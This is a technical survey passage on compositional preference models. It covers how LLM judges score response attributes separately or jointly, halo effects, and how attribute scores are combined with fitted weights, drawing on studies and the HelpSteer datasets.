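The prompts in this study resemble what people ask a chat assistant, but the judges gave holistic scores, so the results don't show how often separate attribute scores tie. Some attributes probably produce more ties than overall quality does. On Go and colleagues' length item, for example, any reply of reasonable length could earn a 10. But in a compositional preference model, a tie on one attribute matters less than a tie on a holistic score would, because the other attributes can still separate the two responses.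 A developer who wants to use the average should first check that it works with the chosen judge on a few hundred labelled pairs.

### Scoring attributes separately or together

A judge can also score the whole rubric in one request, which cuts the number of requests from C × n to n, though the cost may fall by less. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, scoring one attribute at a time took 4.9 times as many requests as scoring whole rubrics, but cost only about 1.8 times as much for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both judges wrote an explanation for every attribute in either mode, and the explanations made up much of the cost. Joint scoring would save more with Go and colleagues' judges, which output only a number, because almost all of their cost comes from reading the same conversation 13 times.

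The same paper compared the accuracy of the two modes across three judges and nine sets of human-rated material. Only four of the 27 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. On a set of learner essays, whole-rubric scoring was more accurate by 5.9 points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini. It was less accurate by 5.3 points for Luna on answers to questions from Reddit, and by 4.5 points for Gemini on chat replies from HelpSteer2. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only the two gains on essays were still clearly significant.

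On the HelpSteer2 replies, which are the most relevant here, the judges matched the human score exactly in 39 to 55 percent of cases when they scored attributes separately, and in 39 to 50 percent when they scored them together. A constant prediction was right 60 percent of the time. Low exact agreement matters less when comparing two responses, because the judges tended to give lower scores than people did, and equal harshness towards both responses cancels out. But 90 replies are too few to show whether separate or joint scoring is better for chat.

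The modes can be similarly accurate and still give different scores. Across all nine sets, switching modes changed Luna's verdict in 24.3 percent of cases, Gemini's in 11.6 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's in 22.6 percent. Repeating identical whole-rubric requests on a tenth of the material changed a smaller share of verdicts for each judge (13.8, 7.4 and 12.1 percent respectively), so ordinary variation explains only some of these changes.

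*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) examines why joint scores differ from separate ones. In one test, judge models scored responses to FLASK, a set of general instructions, from 1 to 5 on comprehension, factuality and readability. Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters gave the same score separately and jointly only 70 to 72 percent of the time, although repeating an evaluation produced the same score at least 98 percent of the time. On science questions scored from 0 to 4, the largest model's average gap between separate and joint scores grew from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. Changing the order of the criteria also changed the scores, as did adding criteria from a different conversation.

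Scoring attributes together instead of separately can raise one score and lower another. In one example, a judge scored a plausible but imprecise answer to a fill-in-the-blank question about business ethics. It gave the answer 3 for both comprehension and factuality when it scored the attributes separately, but 4 for comprehension and 2 for factuality when it scored them together. If joint scoring only spread one overall impression across all the attributes, both scores should have moved in the same direction.

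Scoring each criterion separately doesn't always give better scores. On medical conversations, the two smaller models in the study agreed more with GPT-4.1 when they judged all criteria together, while the two larger ones agreed more when they judged them separately. The paper also points out that related criteria can give a judge useful context. For example, a judge who has just been asked about factuality may read a technical claim more carefully before deciding whether it is relevant.

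For ranking whole models, it may not matter much whether the judge scores attributes together or one at a time. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tried both modes on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from users. Scoring attributes one at a time changed the scores considerably but left the ranking of the models largely intact. A preference model has a harder task because it must order two responses to a single prompt, so errors can't average out over many questions. It is also safer for a developer to keep to one mode, because weights fitted to separate scores may not suit joint scores, even from the same judge.

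### Halo effect or real quality

Thirteen attribute scores are only useful if they measure more than one thing, and the halo effect is a reason to doubt that they do. Scoring each attribute in a separate request prevents one score from influencing the next, but the judge still reads the whole response each time, so the same overall impression can influence every score.

The Java example may show a halo effect. On the original scale, the reply "Robots" scored 2 out of 10 for factuality. It is a poor answer, but it isn't false, since people do program robots in Java. The answer's poor quality may have lowered its factuality score, or GPT-3.5 may have treated "fully correct" as requiring a complete answer. Any halo effect was limited, because the one-word reply scored as high for readability as the full sentence.

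Correlated scores alone can't prove a halo effect, because even a perfect judge would produce them if good responses tend to be good in several ways.

Suppose half the responses in a dataset come from a strong assistant and half from a weak one. The strong assistant averages 4 points higher on both factuality and readability. Within each assistant's responses, the two qualities are uncorrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 1 point. Across the dataset, the difference between the assistants adds 4 to the variance of each quality and 4 to their covariance. The correlation is therefore 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, even without a halo effect.

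A better test would change one quality and keep the others the same. A developer could replace a correct date in a response with a wrong one and score both versions. The factuality score should fall and the readability score should stay the same. If the readability score also falls, the judge isn't scoring the two qualities separately. The developer could also make the sentences clumsy without changing any facts, which should lower only the readability score.

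### Five attributes on Arena-Hard Auto

Feuer and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that judges fail to separate attributes. They had four judge models compare responses from various assistants with those of a baseline model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. In a single request, the judge chose one of five verdicts for each attribute, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", considered how much each attribute should matter for the question, and gave an overall verdict.

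The rank correlation between attribute scores, averaged over the four judges, was above 0.93 for most pairs of attributes. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges could not meaningfully tell the attributes apart.

Part of this correlation must reflect real differences in quality, however. The assistants in this comparison ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. A model that weak will do badly on correctness, completeness and style alike. In best-of-n selection, a preference model compares responses from a single assistant. These differ much less in overall quality, so the correlations between their attribute scores could be considerably lower.

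The wording of the prompt may also have contributed. According to the prompt, short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness, and correctness includes following instructions about style. The definitions overlapped, even though the judges were instructed not to mix the attributes.

Feuer and colleagues also tested whether the attribute scores explained the overall verdict. They fitted a regression that predicts the verdict from the five scores, and a second one that also allows for curves and for interactions between attributes. The share of variance that neither could explain was:

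| Judge model | Unexplained variance in the overall verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

For the last of these judges, the attribute scores barely predict which response it preferred overall. It may have based its preferences on qualities outside the rubric, or they may have been largely noise.

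Two features of the set-up probably inflate these figures. First, the prompt told the judges to choose new weights for each question, while the regression assumes one formula for all of them. A judge that rightly gave correctness more weight in mathematics than in poetry would add to the unexplained variance. Second, the researchers recorded unreadable verdicts as "no preference", and these made up 13 to 17 percent of DeepSeek's verdicts in the two main settings. Unreadable verdicts can't be the whole explanation, because they made up less than 1 percent of QwQ's verdicts in one setting, where more than half of the variance was still unexplained.

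This second result matters less than the first for compositional preference models. Those models don't use the judge's overall verdict, so a judge that scores the attributes well but combines them badly can still be useful. Attribute scores that are near copies of each other are a bigger problem, because they give the fitted formula little distinct information to combine.

### Halo in essay scoring

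Researchers who study essay marking have methods for separating halo from real quality. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied them to 12 judge models from four companies. The study was pre-registered, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed before any data were collected. The main material was 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which awards up to 200 points for each of five competencies. The judges scored all five in one request.

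The method estimates how good each essay is overall, how severe each judge is and how hard it is to score well on each competency, then uses these estimates to predict every score. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. If a judge's residuals for one essay are all positive, the judge was more generous to that essay than expected on every competency. The method measures halo as the average correlation between the residuals on different competencies.

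The judges' scores had correlations of 0.48 to 0.79 before this adjustment. The residual halo averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across the judges. Much, but not all, of the original correlation therefore reflected real differences between essays.

Sunkavalli calculated the same statistic for trained human raters on two sets of English essays. It was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other. This suggested that the judge models had at least as much halo as people, but the people and the models scored different essays, in different languages and on different attributes.

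Sunkavalli therefore had the judge models score the same English essays on the same attributes as the human raters. This reversed the result, with the models now showing less halo than the human raters. On the first set of essays, the median halo was 0.19 for the models, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the second, it was 0.37 for the models, against 0.53 and 0.59. No model exceeded the higher human value on either set. Sunkavalli treats this check as the better estimate, but he considers the question unresolved because he added the check after seeing the first result.

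The human figures also changed greatly between the two analyses, although the raters' scores were the same. This is probably because the method compares each rater with an estimate of quality that depends on who else is in the analysis. With only two human raters, an impression they share counts as real quality. When 11 judge models join them, the estimate mostly reflects the models' scores, and a person who rates an essay higher overall than the models do will have positive residuals on every attribute. The method would then record halo even if the person was right. Residual halo therefore partly measures disagreement about overall quality, and figures from different studies can't be compared directly.

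A further experiment partly avoids this problem by comparing the same judges on the same essays. Six of the cheaper models scored each ENEM competency in a separate request. Residual halo fell for five of the six, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. This is the best evidence so far for Go and colleagues' practice of asking about one attribute at a time. The remaining 0.16 suggests that separate requests reduce halo without eliminating it, although some of it could come from attributes that really are correlated.

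Student essays are an easier case than chat in some ways, because they belong to one genre and the exam defines its competencies in detail. A chat assistant writes recipes, computer code and condolence messages, which call for different levels of detail. It is unknown whether scoring each attribute in a separate request would also halve the halo effect in chat scores.

### Why consistent scores don't show a good judge

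Feuer and colleagues also compared judges using Cronbach's alpha, a statistic from psychological testing that measures whether the items in a test rank people consistently. Here the assistants take the place of the people and the benchmark questions take the place of the test items. With n questions, alpha for one attribute is:

α = n/(n − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances on each question / variance of the total score)

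Alpha is high when assistants that score well on one question also score well on the others. It was about 0.9 or higher for correctness, completeness and style with all four judges. Feuer and colleagues call this excellent internal consistency.

A bad judge can get an equally high alpha if it recognises each assistant by its writing style and gives all of that assistant's responses the same correctness score, whatever they contain. If the variance of these scores between assistants is v, the variances on the n questions add up to nv, while the variance of the total is n²v. Alpha is then n/(n − 1) × (1 − 1/n), which is exactly 1, so the judge is perfectly consistent even though it has not checked any facts. Calculating alpha across attributes instead of questions would have a similar problem, since a strong halo effect would raise it.

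*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested KR-20, the yes/no version of this statistic, on answers whose correct verdicts were known. Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions by including some of the ten points on a checklist and leaving out others. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which points each answer contained. In the 180 cases where its output was usable, it got 4.72 percent of the verdicts wrong.

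KR-20 was 0.5223 for Claude's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a value of 0.52 is not evidence of a mediocre judge. KR-20 mostly reflects how much the answers differ from one another. In simulations with Claude's error rate, Zhu moved it from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how widely the number of points varied across answers. In another pair of simulations, a judge with a 10 percent error rate got 0.451 and a judge with a 20 percent error rate got 0.457, because the second judge scored a more varied set of answers.

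This criticism applies only partly to Feuer and colleagues. All four of their judges worked on the same benchmark, so differences in the material can't explain the differences in alpha between them. But Zhu points out that alpha still may not rank judges by accuracy, because it depends on the pattern of their errors as well as the number. Claude's errors tended to occur together in the same answers, which made it look more consistent than scattered errors would have. When Zhu scattered errors at random at the same rates, KR-20 fell to 0.470 on average.

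Comparing Claude's verdicts with the correct ones was more informative. Claude marked 10.4 percent of the missing points as present, but only 0.1 percent of the present points as missing. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer would know which lines to rewrite. Developers could check factuality scores for chat responses in a similar way if someone verified the claims. Readability and relevance have no answer key, and the closest substitute is human ratings, which also have halo effects.

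## How attribute scores are combined into a preference

Go and colleagues combine a response's 13 attribute scores and its length into a single preference score. They use a weighted sum, with weights chosen to fit human preferences. Anyone with these 14 numbers and the weights can check a prediction by hand.

### Fitting the weights

The procedure has four steps:

1. Standardize each score by subtracting its average over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation.
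2. For each preference pair, subtract the second response's scores from the first's.
3. Fit a logistic regression that uses these 14 differences to predict which response the person preferred.
4. To score a single response, multiply each of its standardized scores by the weight for that attribute and add up the results.

If d₁ to d₁₄ are the differences between responses A and B, and w₁ to w₁₄ are the weights, the model predicts:

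p(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₁₄d₁₄)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum as the score R. It has no constant term, so swapping A and B turns a prediction of 70 percent into 30 percent.

The regression also penalizes large weights, a technique called regularization, which makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. Penalizing the absolute size of the weights can push some to exactly zero, which removes those attributes from the model. Penalizing their squares shrinks all the weights and tends to share weight between overlapping attributes. Go and colleagues chose the type and strength of the penalty by cross-validation, fitting the model on four fifths of the training data, testing it on the remaining fifth, and repeating this for each fifth. They describe the penalty as a way to select the most important attributes, but none of the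 14 weights they report is zero.

### A worked example

The table applies the weights for GPT-3.5's scores to the two replies about Java, the full sentence and the single word "Robots". It covers the five attributes that Go and colleagues show for this pair.

| Attribute | Full sentence | "Robots" | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.209 | 0.509 | 0.700 | 0.246 | 0.172 |
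| Readability | 0.559 | 0.559 | 0 | 0.184 | 0 |
| Enough detail | 0.913 | −0.075 | 0.988 | 0.235 | 0.232 |
| Factuality | 1.690 | −0.569 | 2.259 | 0.187 | 0.422 |
| Considers context | 2.117 | −0.239 | 2.356 | 0.043 | 0.101 |

The contributions add up to about 0.93, and sigmoid(0.93) is about 0.72. The model therefore predicts from these five attributes alone that about 72 people in 100 would prefer the full sentence.

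The full prediction also depends on the other nine inputs, but Go and colleagues don't give those values for this pair. Most of the weights on these inputs are small, but their combined effect could still matter. If the full sentence were one standard deviation ahead on all nine, the prediction would rise to 79 percent.

Factuality contributes the most even though helpfulness has a larger weight, because the two replies differ so much in factuality. The low factuality score for "Robots" is the most doubtful in the table, because the reply isn't false. If "Robots" had received the same factuality score as the full sentence, the prediction would fall to 62 percent. The breakdown lets a developer find and question that score.

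### Why a weight is not a measure of importance

Go and colleagues write that each weight indicates how important its attribute is for predicting preferences. That is only true in a limited sense.

Each weight applies to a difference of one standard deviation, which is about 2 points on the original scale for detail but about 3.5 for factuality. So although helpfulness has the largest weight, one extra point for detail adds more to the combined score (about 0.12) than one extra point for helpfulness (0.09) or factuality (0.05).

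The weights also depend on the judge model. Go and colleagues fitted them for two judges, using the same attributes and the same human preference dataset:

| Attribute | Weight with GPT-3.5 | Weight with Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Length of the response | 0.101 | 0.075 |
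| Specificity | 0.094 | 0.106 |
| Biased (10 = not biased) | 0.086 | 0.178 |
| Relevance | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| Easy to understand | 0.069 | 0.124 |
| Considers context | 0.043 | 0.420 |
| Too long (10 = not too long) | 0.016 | 0.081 |
| Repetitive (10 = not repetitive) | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Intent | −0.008 | 0.024 |
| Considers individual preferences | −0.056 | −0.042 |

The rank correlation between the two judges' weights is only 0.27, although Go and colleagues describe the order as generally consistent apart from a few attributes. Detail and factuality come second and third with both judges, but helpfulness drops from first to ninth, consideration of context rises from tenth to first, and readability changes sign.

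A weight shows what an attribute score adds to the prediction once the other scores are known, so helpfulness's lower weight with Flan-T5 as the judge can't mean that people value helpfulness less. If a judge scores helpfulness inaccurately but a related attribute accurately, the regression will give most of the weight to the related attribute. An attribute can also have a small weight because the other scores already contain the same information. Flan-T5's helpfulness score has a weight of only 0.037, yet in the best-of-16 test, selecting responses by that score alone did nearly as well as using all 14 inputs.

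Similarly, Flan-T5's negative weight for readability applies when two responses have equal scores on everything else, including ease of understanding, so it doesn't show that people dislike readable answers. The weights are −0.120 for readability and 0.124 for ease of understanding, so if a response gains one standard deviation on both, the effects almost cancel out.

### Correlated scores and unstable weights

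A model's weights can change while its predictions stay nearly the same. Suppose a judge scores readability and clarity, and the two scores almost always rise and fall together. Fitting the model to three samples of preference pairs might give three different sets of weights. The table shows each fitted model's prediction that people will prefer response A to response B.

| A's lead in readability | A's lead in clarity | Weights 0.6 and −0.2 | Weights 0.2 and 0.2 | Weights −0.1 and 0.5 |
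|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2.0 | 1.9 | 69% | 69% | 68% |
| −0.5 | −0.6 | 46% | 45% | 44% |
| 1.0 | −1.0 | 69% | 50% | 35% |

In the first three rows, where the attributes rise and fall together, the models' predictions differ by at most 2 percentage points. Ordinary preference data would contain mostly pairs like these, so it would be of little help in distinguishing the models. Taken at face value, though, the first set of weights would imply that people dislike clarity, and the third that they dislike readability.

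The size of the problem depends on the correlation. In an ordinary linear regression with two standardized inputs, a correlation of ρ multiplies the standard error of each weight by 1/√(1 − ρ²). At a correlation of 0.95, each weight is about 3.2 times as uncertain as it would be with uncorrelated inputs, but the standard error of their sum is more than a quarter smaller. The regression can therefore estimate how much the inputs' shared quality matters, but not how much each input contributes separately.

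This matters for predictions when a response is readable but unclear, because the three models' predictions are then completely different (last row of the table). Such responses may be rare in the training data, but best-of-n selection could find more of them because it selects for unusually high scores.

More data reduces this kind of instability. Go and colleagues had thousands of pairs, so chance is probably not the main reason their two sets of weights differ. The two judges scored the same responses differently, and more preference pairs would not change that.

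### What a weighted sum assumes

In a weighted sum, a high score on one attribute can make up for a low score on another. Suppose one response gets a 10 for factuality, another gets a 1, and all their other scores are equal. With the weights for GPT-3.5, the model predicts that only 62 percent of people would prefer the first response. If the second scored four points higher for detail, the two would be almost tied.

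This may describe the data correctly, since the crowdworkers probably checked few facts. But a developer who wants an accurate assistant probably wouldn't weight the attributes this way.

One alternative is to set a threshold, such as rejecting every response with a factuality score below 4 and ranking the rest by the weighted sum. A high score for detail could then no longer make up for a low factuality score. But a small scoring error near the threshold can determine whether a response is rejected. Go and colleagues also show a reply that credits the Mona Lisa to Gian Lorenzo Bernini. GPT-3.5 gave it a 1 for factuality, but gave the "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" reply a 5. A threshold of 4 would reject the first and keep the second. In the weighted sum, the same four-point difference changes the score by only about 0.2.

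A weighted sum also gives each attribute the same effect whatever the other scores are. Detail may be valuable in a correct answer but harmful in a wrong one, because it makes the error more convincing. A developer can represent this with an interaction, an extra input equal to the product of two scores. With 14 inputs there are 91 possible pairs, so adding every interaction would make the model much harder to check and more likely to overfit.

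Instead of fitting weights, the developer can standardize the scores, make sure that higher is better on every attribute, and take the average. This needs no preference data and avoids unstable weights. In the Java example, the full sentence wins by an average of 1.26 standard deviations across the five attributes. When attributes are strongly correlated, equal weights rank most responses in nearly the same order as fitted weights, as in the first three rows of the readability and clarity example. However, equal weights count overlapping attributes twice and give irrelevant attributes as much influence as important ones. They also can't be used for a neutral attribute such as verbosity until someone decides which direction is better.

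If the developer fixes any of these rules in advance, it treats every prompt alike, so detail gets the same weight for a tax question as for a condolence message. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which compared 17 sources of preference pairs, provides evidence that this can go wrong. Choosing the more verbose response matched the label 79 percent of the time in Nectar, a dataset labelled by AI, but only 27 percent of the time in PPE Best-of-K, whose labels come from benchmarks. Weights fitted to one dataset would favour the wrong length on the other. Some reward models address this with a network that chooses the weights for each prompt.

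### Different weights for different people

People also differ in what they want from a response. *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) replaced the weighted sum with a small neural network that predicts how a particular person would rate a conversation.

The rubric has nine questions about conversations between a user and an assistant that gives technical help. Four concern sources: whether the references could answer the user's questions, how many claims have citations, whether the citations support the claims, and whether better sources were available. The others cover naturalness, redundancy, conciseness, the number of exchanges and the user's overall satisfaction. Most of the questions have four possible answers, each with a description, but the satisfaction question uses a plain scale from 1 to 4.

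GPT-3.5 answers each question in a separate request. The network receives the probability of every possible answer, not just the most likely one. It has two hidden layers of 10 to 100 units each. Every layer adds parameters specific to the individual human judge to those shared by all judges, so the network can learn that one person rarely gives a 4 or that another cares more about citations. Training starts with all nine questions and then focuses on satisfaction.

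Hashemi and colleagues trained the network on 741 ratings that 24 professional annotators gave to 250 artificial conversations. They tested it on 223 real conversations that 13 of the same annotators had with the assistant and rated. The table gives the root-mean-square error in predicted satisfaction, which measures the typical size of an error and gives large errors more weight.

| Prediction method | Artificial conversations | Real conversations |
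|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's most likely answer | 0.984 | 1.186 |
| GPT-3.5's probability-weighted average | 0.856 | 0.901 |
| The average training rating every time | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Network using only the satisfaction question | 0.801 | 0.784 |
| Network using all nine questions | 0.396 | 0.422 |

The full network's error was 0.422, about half that of GPT-3.5's weighted average. That average is a weak baseline, since giving every conversation the same rating did better. The network that used only the satisfaction question is a more informative comparison, and its error was 0.784. Both networks learned from the same people's ratings, so the improvement should come from the eight additional questions.

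These figures are hard to reconcile with the correlation between predicted and actual satisfaction, which was only 0.401 on the artificial conversations and 0.350 on the real ones. A prediction whose correlation with the ratings is r can't have an error below the standard deviation of the ratings multiplied by √(1 − r²). The error from always predicting the average implies a standard deviation of about 0.82 for the artificial conversations. With a correlation of 0.401, the lowest possible error would be about 0.75, but the reported error is 0.396.

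Both figures could be right if the correlation was calculated separately for each person. The network might predict each person's average rating well but predict poorly which conversations that person liked best. The modest correlation would then matter more for a preference model, which has to rank responses for the same user.

Removing the network's parameters for individual judges raised the error on real conversations from 0.422 to 0.601, the largest increase from any single change. Removing the question about how many claims had citations raised it to 0.573, while removing the redundancy question made almost no difference. When the network received the annotators' own answers to the other eight questions, the correlation with satisfaction rose to 0.717. The rubric therefore covers much of what the annotators cared about, and GPT-3.5's answers are the weaker part of the system.

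A network fitted to individuals also has no parameters for a new user. Hashemi and colleagues suggest averaging its predictions for a group of trusted judges, so someone must decide whose preferences should count.

### Judge models that agree on attributes but choose different winners

Judge models also appear to weigh attributes differently from one another. Cao and colleagues had 21 of them compare 50,013 pairs of responses. Each judge chose an overall winner and, in separate requests, picked the response with more of each of 87 attributes, such as specificity, empathy and factual accuracy. The judges answered each attribute question twice, with the order of the responses reversed, and Cao and colleagues kept an answer only if the judge picked the same response both times. The main analysis excludes two judges that strongly favored whichever response came second.

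In one case, 8 of the remaining 19 judges preferred the first of two home workout plans and 11 preferred the second. All 19 agreed that the second plan was more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer agreed that the first was more insightful. Across the whole dataset, two judges still agreed on 85.9 percent of the attribute comparisons when they chose different winners, compared with 91.9 percent when they chose the same one.

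The high agreement figure for judges that disagreed about the winner covers only comparisons in which both judges gave consistent answers, about 22 percent of the total for these pairs. When Cao and colleagues used only the first answer from each judge, agreement fell to 69.5 percent. Measured this way, judges agreed about attributes (76.5 percent) no more often than about winners (76.7 percent). The judges therefore agree on the clear differences between responses, but not on all differences.

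The judges also agreed least on some of the attributes that most influenced their overall verdicts. In an analysis of all 21 judges, agreement between judges that chose different winners was 64.2 percent for factual accuracy and 66.0 percent for the correctness of the final answer. Agreement averaged 76.8 percent for the most influential quarter of attributes and 87.1 percent for the least influential quarter.

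Cao and colleagues estimated how much weight each judge gives each attribute by fitting a logistic regression to that judge's own verdicts. The regression resembles Go and colleagues' model, but each input records only which response has more of an attribute, not by how much. The average correlation between two judges' weights was 0.609. When the same judge's weights were fitted on separate halves of the data, the two sets agreed much more closely, with a reliability of at least 0.911, so chance can't explain most of the difference between judges.

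The weights could still differ because each judge had scored the attributes differently, as may have happened with GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5. Cao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using the majority's attribute comparisons as inputs for every judge. The correlation between weights stayed low, at 0.575. For example, Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while the older Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. The models predicted the judges' verdicts almost as well as before (82.0 percent, compared with 82.2).

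This is good evidence that different priorities cause some of the disagreement, but they aren't the only cause. Replacing a judge's attribute comparisons with another judge's lowered prediction accuracy to 73.9 percent, while replacing its weights lowered it only to 79.9 percent. The two replacements aren't equally large changes, so this doesn't show which cause matters more.

Another test used only pairs for which two judges both had consistent answers on at least 20 attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners for 14.5 percent of these pairs. Raising the minimum to 40 attributes lowered this to 7.5 percent, so some of the disagreement may have come from attributes that one of the judges hadn't answered consistently.

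### Changing a judge's priorities

If two judges differ mainly in their weights, a developer can change a judge's preferences without retraining it. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons and fitted new weights to the labels in each of the 17 datasets. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.48 percent for the judges' own verdicts to 71.97 percent with the new weights, and all 21 judges improved. One dataset, RM-Bench, inflates this gain because length and formatting were nearly enough to identify the right answer in the pairs used. Without that dataset, the average gain was 3.99 percentage points.

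Cao and colleagues compared the method with fine-tuning on four judges. With 256 labels per dataset, the method did better for all four. With all the training labels, fine-tuning did better for three of them, probably because it can learn patterns that a weighted sum can't represent.

Judging a pair of responses on 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 requests, compared with one for an overall verdict. Most of the improvement is available with far fewer requests. For the smallest of the four judges, accuracy rose from 63.79 percent to 68.58 percent with the six attributes with the largest weights, and to 69.49 percent with all 87. Listing the same six attributes in the judge's prompt, which leaves the judge to decide how to trade them off, raised accuracy only to 66.83 percent.

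Some of the labels came from people and others from AI models or benchmarks, so better agreement with the labels doesn't always mean better agreement with users. The new weights will also copy any bias in the labels.

### Letting people read and edit their weights

Weights inferred from choices can be wrong, because a choice doesn't reveal the reason for it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) lets people read and correct these weights.

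One method first asks a language model for reasons someone might choose each option in a pair. The model groups these reasons into 10 or 15 attributes, each with a name and a description of each end of its scale. For films, one attribute runs from "emotionally neutral" to "highly emotional". The method then uses a short series of a person's choices to estimate how much weight they give each attribute.

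After each choice, the person sees up to three inferences in plain language, such as that they love emotional depth or aren't interested in action. In one version of the experiment, people could confirm or remove each inference, and in another they could change its strength on a five-level scale. The fitting procedure then adds a penalty that grows as the weights move away from the person's answers. This can help choose between sets of weights that fit the person's choices equally well. In the readability and clarity example, someone could say they care about clarity, which would favour one of those sets.

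Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Each person made 20 choices. Before any editing, the named attributes predicted choices better than the same number of random directions in the data, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The table shows what editing added.

| Type of editing | Change in accuracy, dilemmas | Change in accuracy, films |
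|---|---|---|
| Confirm or remove an inference | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Change the strength of an inference | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The 0.7-point loss was not statistically significant, but the other three changes were. Editing helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, and less as it saw more.

In all four cases, people preferred the summary of their preferences that used their edits, including the film group whose edits didn't improve the predictions. People may like a description of themselves because they helped write it, so their approval isn't enough to show that the weights are right.

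Wojtowicz and colleagues used the method to produce 15 attributes for AI responses, including conciseness, structure, clarity and depth, but did not test editing in this domain. These attributes overlapped more than those for dilemmas, films or wines. On average, the other 14 predicted 46 percent of the variation in each attribute, compared with 10 to 17 percent in the other three domains. Someone who edits the weight for conciseness may therefore also need to change the weight for efficiency, defined as being quick to process and easy to implement.

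## Reward models trained to output attribute scores

In a compositional preference model, the judge model reads an attribute's description every time it scores a response. Developers can instead use the rubric only to collect training data. People read the definitions and rate thousands of responses on each attribute, and a network learns to reproduce their ratings. The trained network receives the conversation and the response without the rubric, and it scores every attribute in one pass, whereas Go and colleagues' method needs 13 requests.

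Trained networks are faster but less flexible than prompted models. A developer can rewrite a flawed attribute in a prompt within minutes, but changing how a trained network scores "correctness" takes new ratings and more training.

### Two datasets of human ratings

NVIDIA built two public datasets for this purpose, HelpSteer and HelpSteer2. Both contain responses rated from 0 to 4 on the same five attributes: overall helpfulness, correctness, coherence (clarity and consistency), complexity and verbosity.

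| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators, all in the US | about 200 | about 1,000 |
| Rated responses | 37,120 | 21,362 |
| Responses per prompt | 4 | 2 |
| Annotators per response | 1 | at least 3 |
| Average length of a response | 497 characters | 1,493 characters |

For HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues tested candidate annotators' English, gave them a training course and had them rate 35 sample responses as a final test. All the responses in the dataset came from one NVIDIA model with 43 billion parameters. HelpSteer2's responses came from several generations of NVIDIA models, the open model Mixtral and human writers. Most of its prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers removed prompts that contained code or were not in English, because the annotators weren't expected to judge them.

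Each HelpSteer response was rated by only one annotator, so the quality of the response can't be separated from the annotator's taste. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues started with three annotators per response and added two more when the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. They then kept the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped prompts if those ratings still differed by more than 2 points. Agreement rose for every attribute. For verbosity, weighted kappa rose from 0.34 to 0.55.

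Part of this increase comes from removing data on which annotators disagreed. The last filter alone raised agreement on helpfulness from 0.71 to 0.79. A new group of annotators would probably show lower agreement than the final figures, especially on the prompts that the filter removed.

### How much the other attributes add to helpfulness

The table shows how closely each attribute's ratings follow the helpfulness ratings.

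| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

In HelpSteer, correctness alone explains 72.7 percent of the variance in helpfulness (the square of their correlation, 0.8525). A linear regression on all four attributes explains 73.0 percent, so the other three together add only 0.3 percentage points. Wang and colleagues nonetheless take the 73.0 percent as evidence that the attributes give a comprehensive account of what makes a response helpful.

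In HelpSteer2, correctness alone explains 89 percent of the variance in helpfulness, so the two attributes are nearly the same. This may be because an answer has to be right to be useful, and because the correctness scale also covers whether the response did what the prompt asked. Raters' overall impressions may also have contributed. If kappa is treated as the reliability of one rater, the average of three raters has a reliability of about 0.92. Two attributes with independent rating errors could then have a correlation of at most about 0.92, slightly below the observed 0.94. This rough calculation suggests that raters who were too generous on one attribute tended to be too generous on the other, as a halo effect would predict.

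Coherence probably became a weaker predictor because its ratings in HelpSteer2 were bunched near the top of the scale. Wang and colleagues take the lower correlation for verbosity to mean that length influenced the annotators less. Another possibility is that the HelpSteer responses were often too short, so extra detail improved them, while the HelpSteer2 responses, three times as long, already had enough.

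### From five scores to one

The network is built like an ordinary preference model, except that its final layer outputs five numbers instead of one. Training minimizes the squared error:

loss = sum over the five attributes of (predicted score − human rating)²

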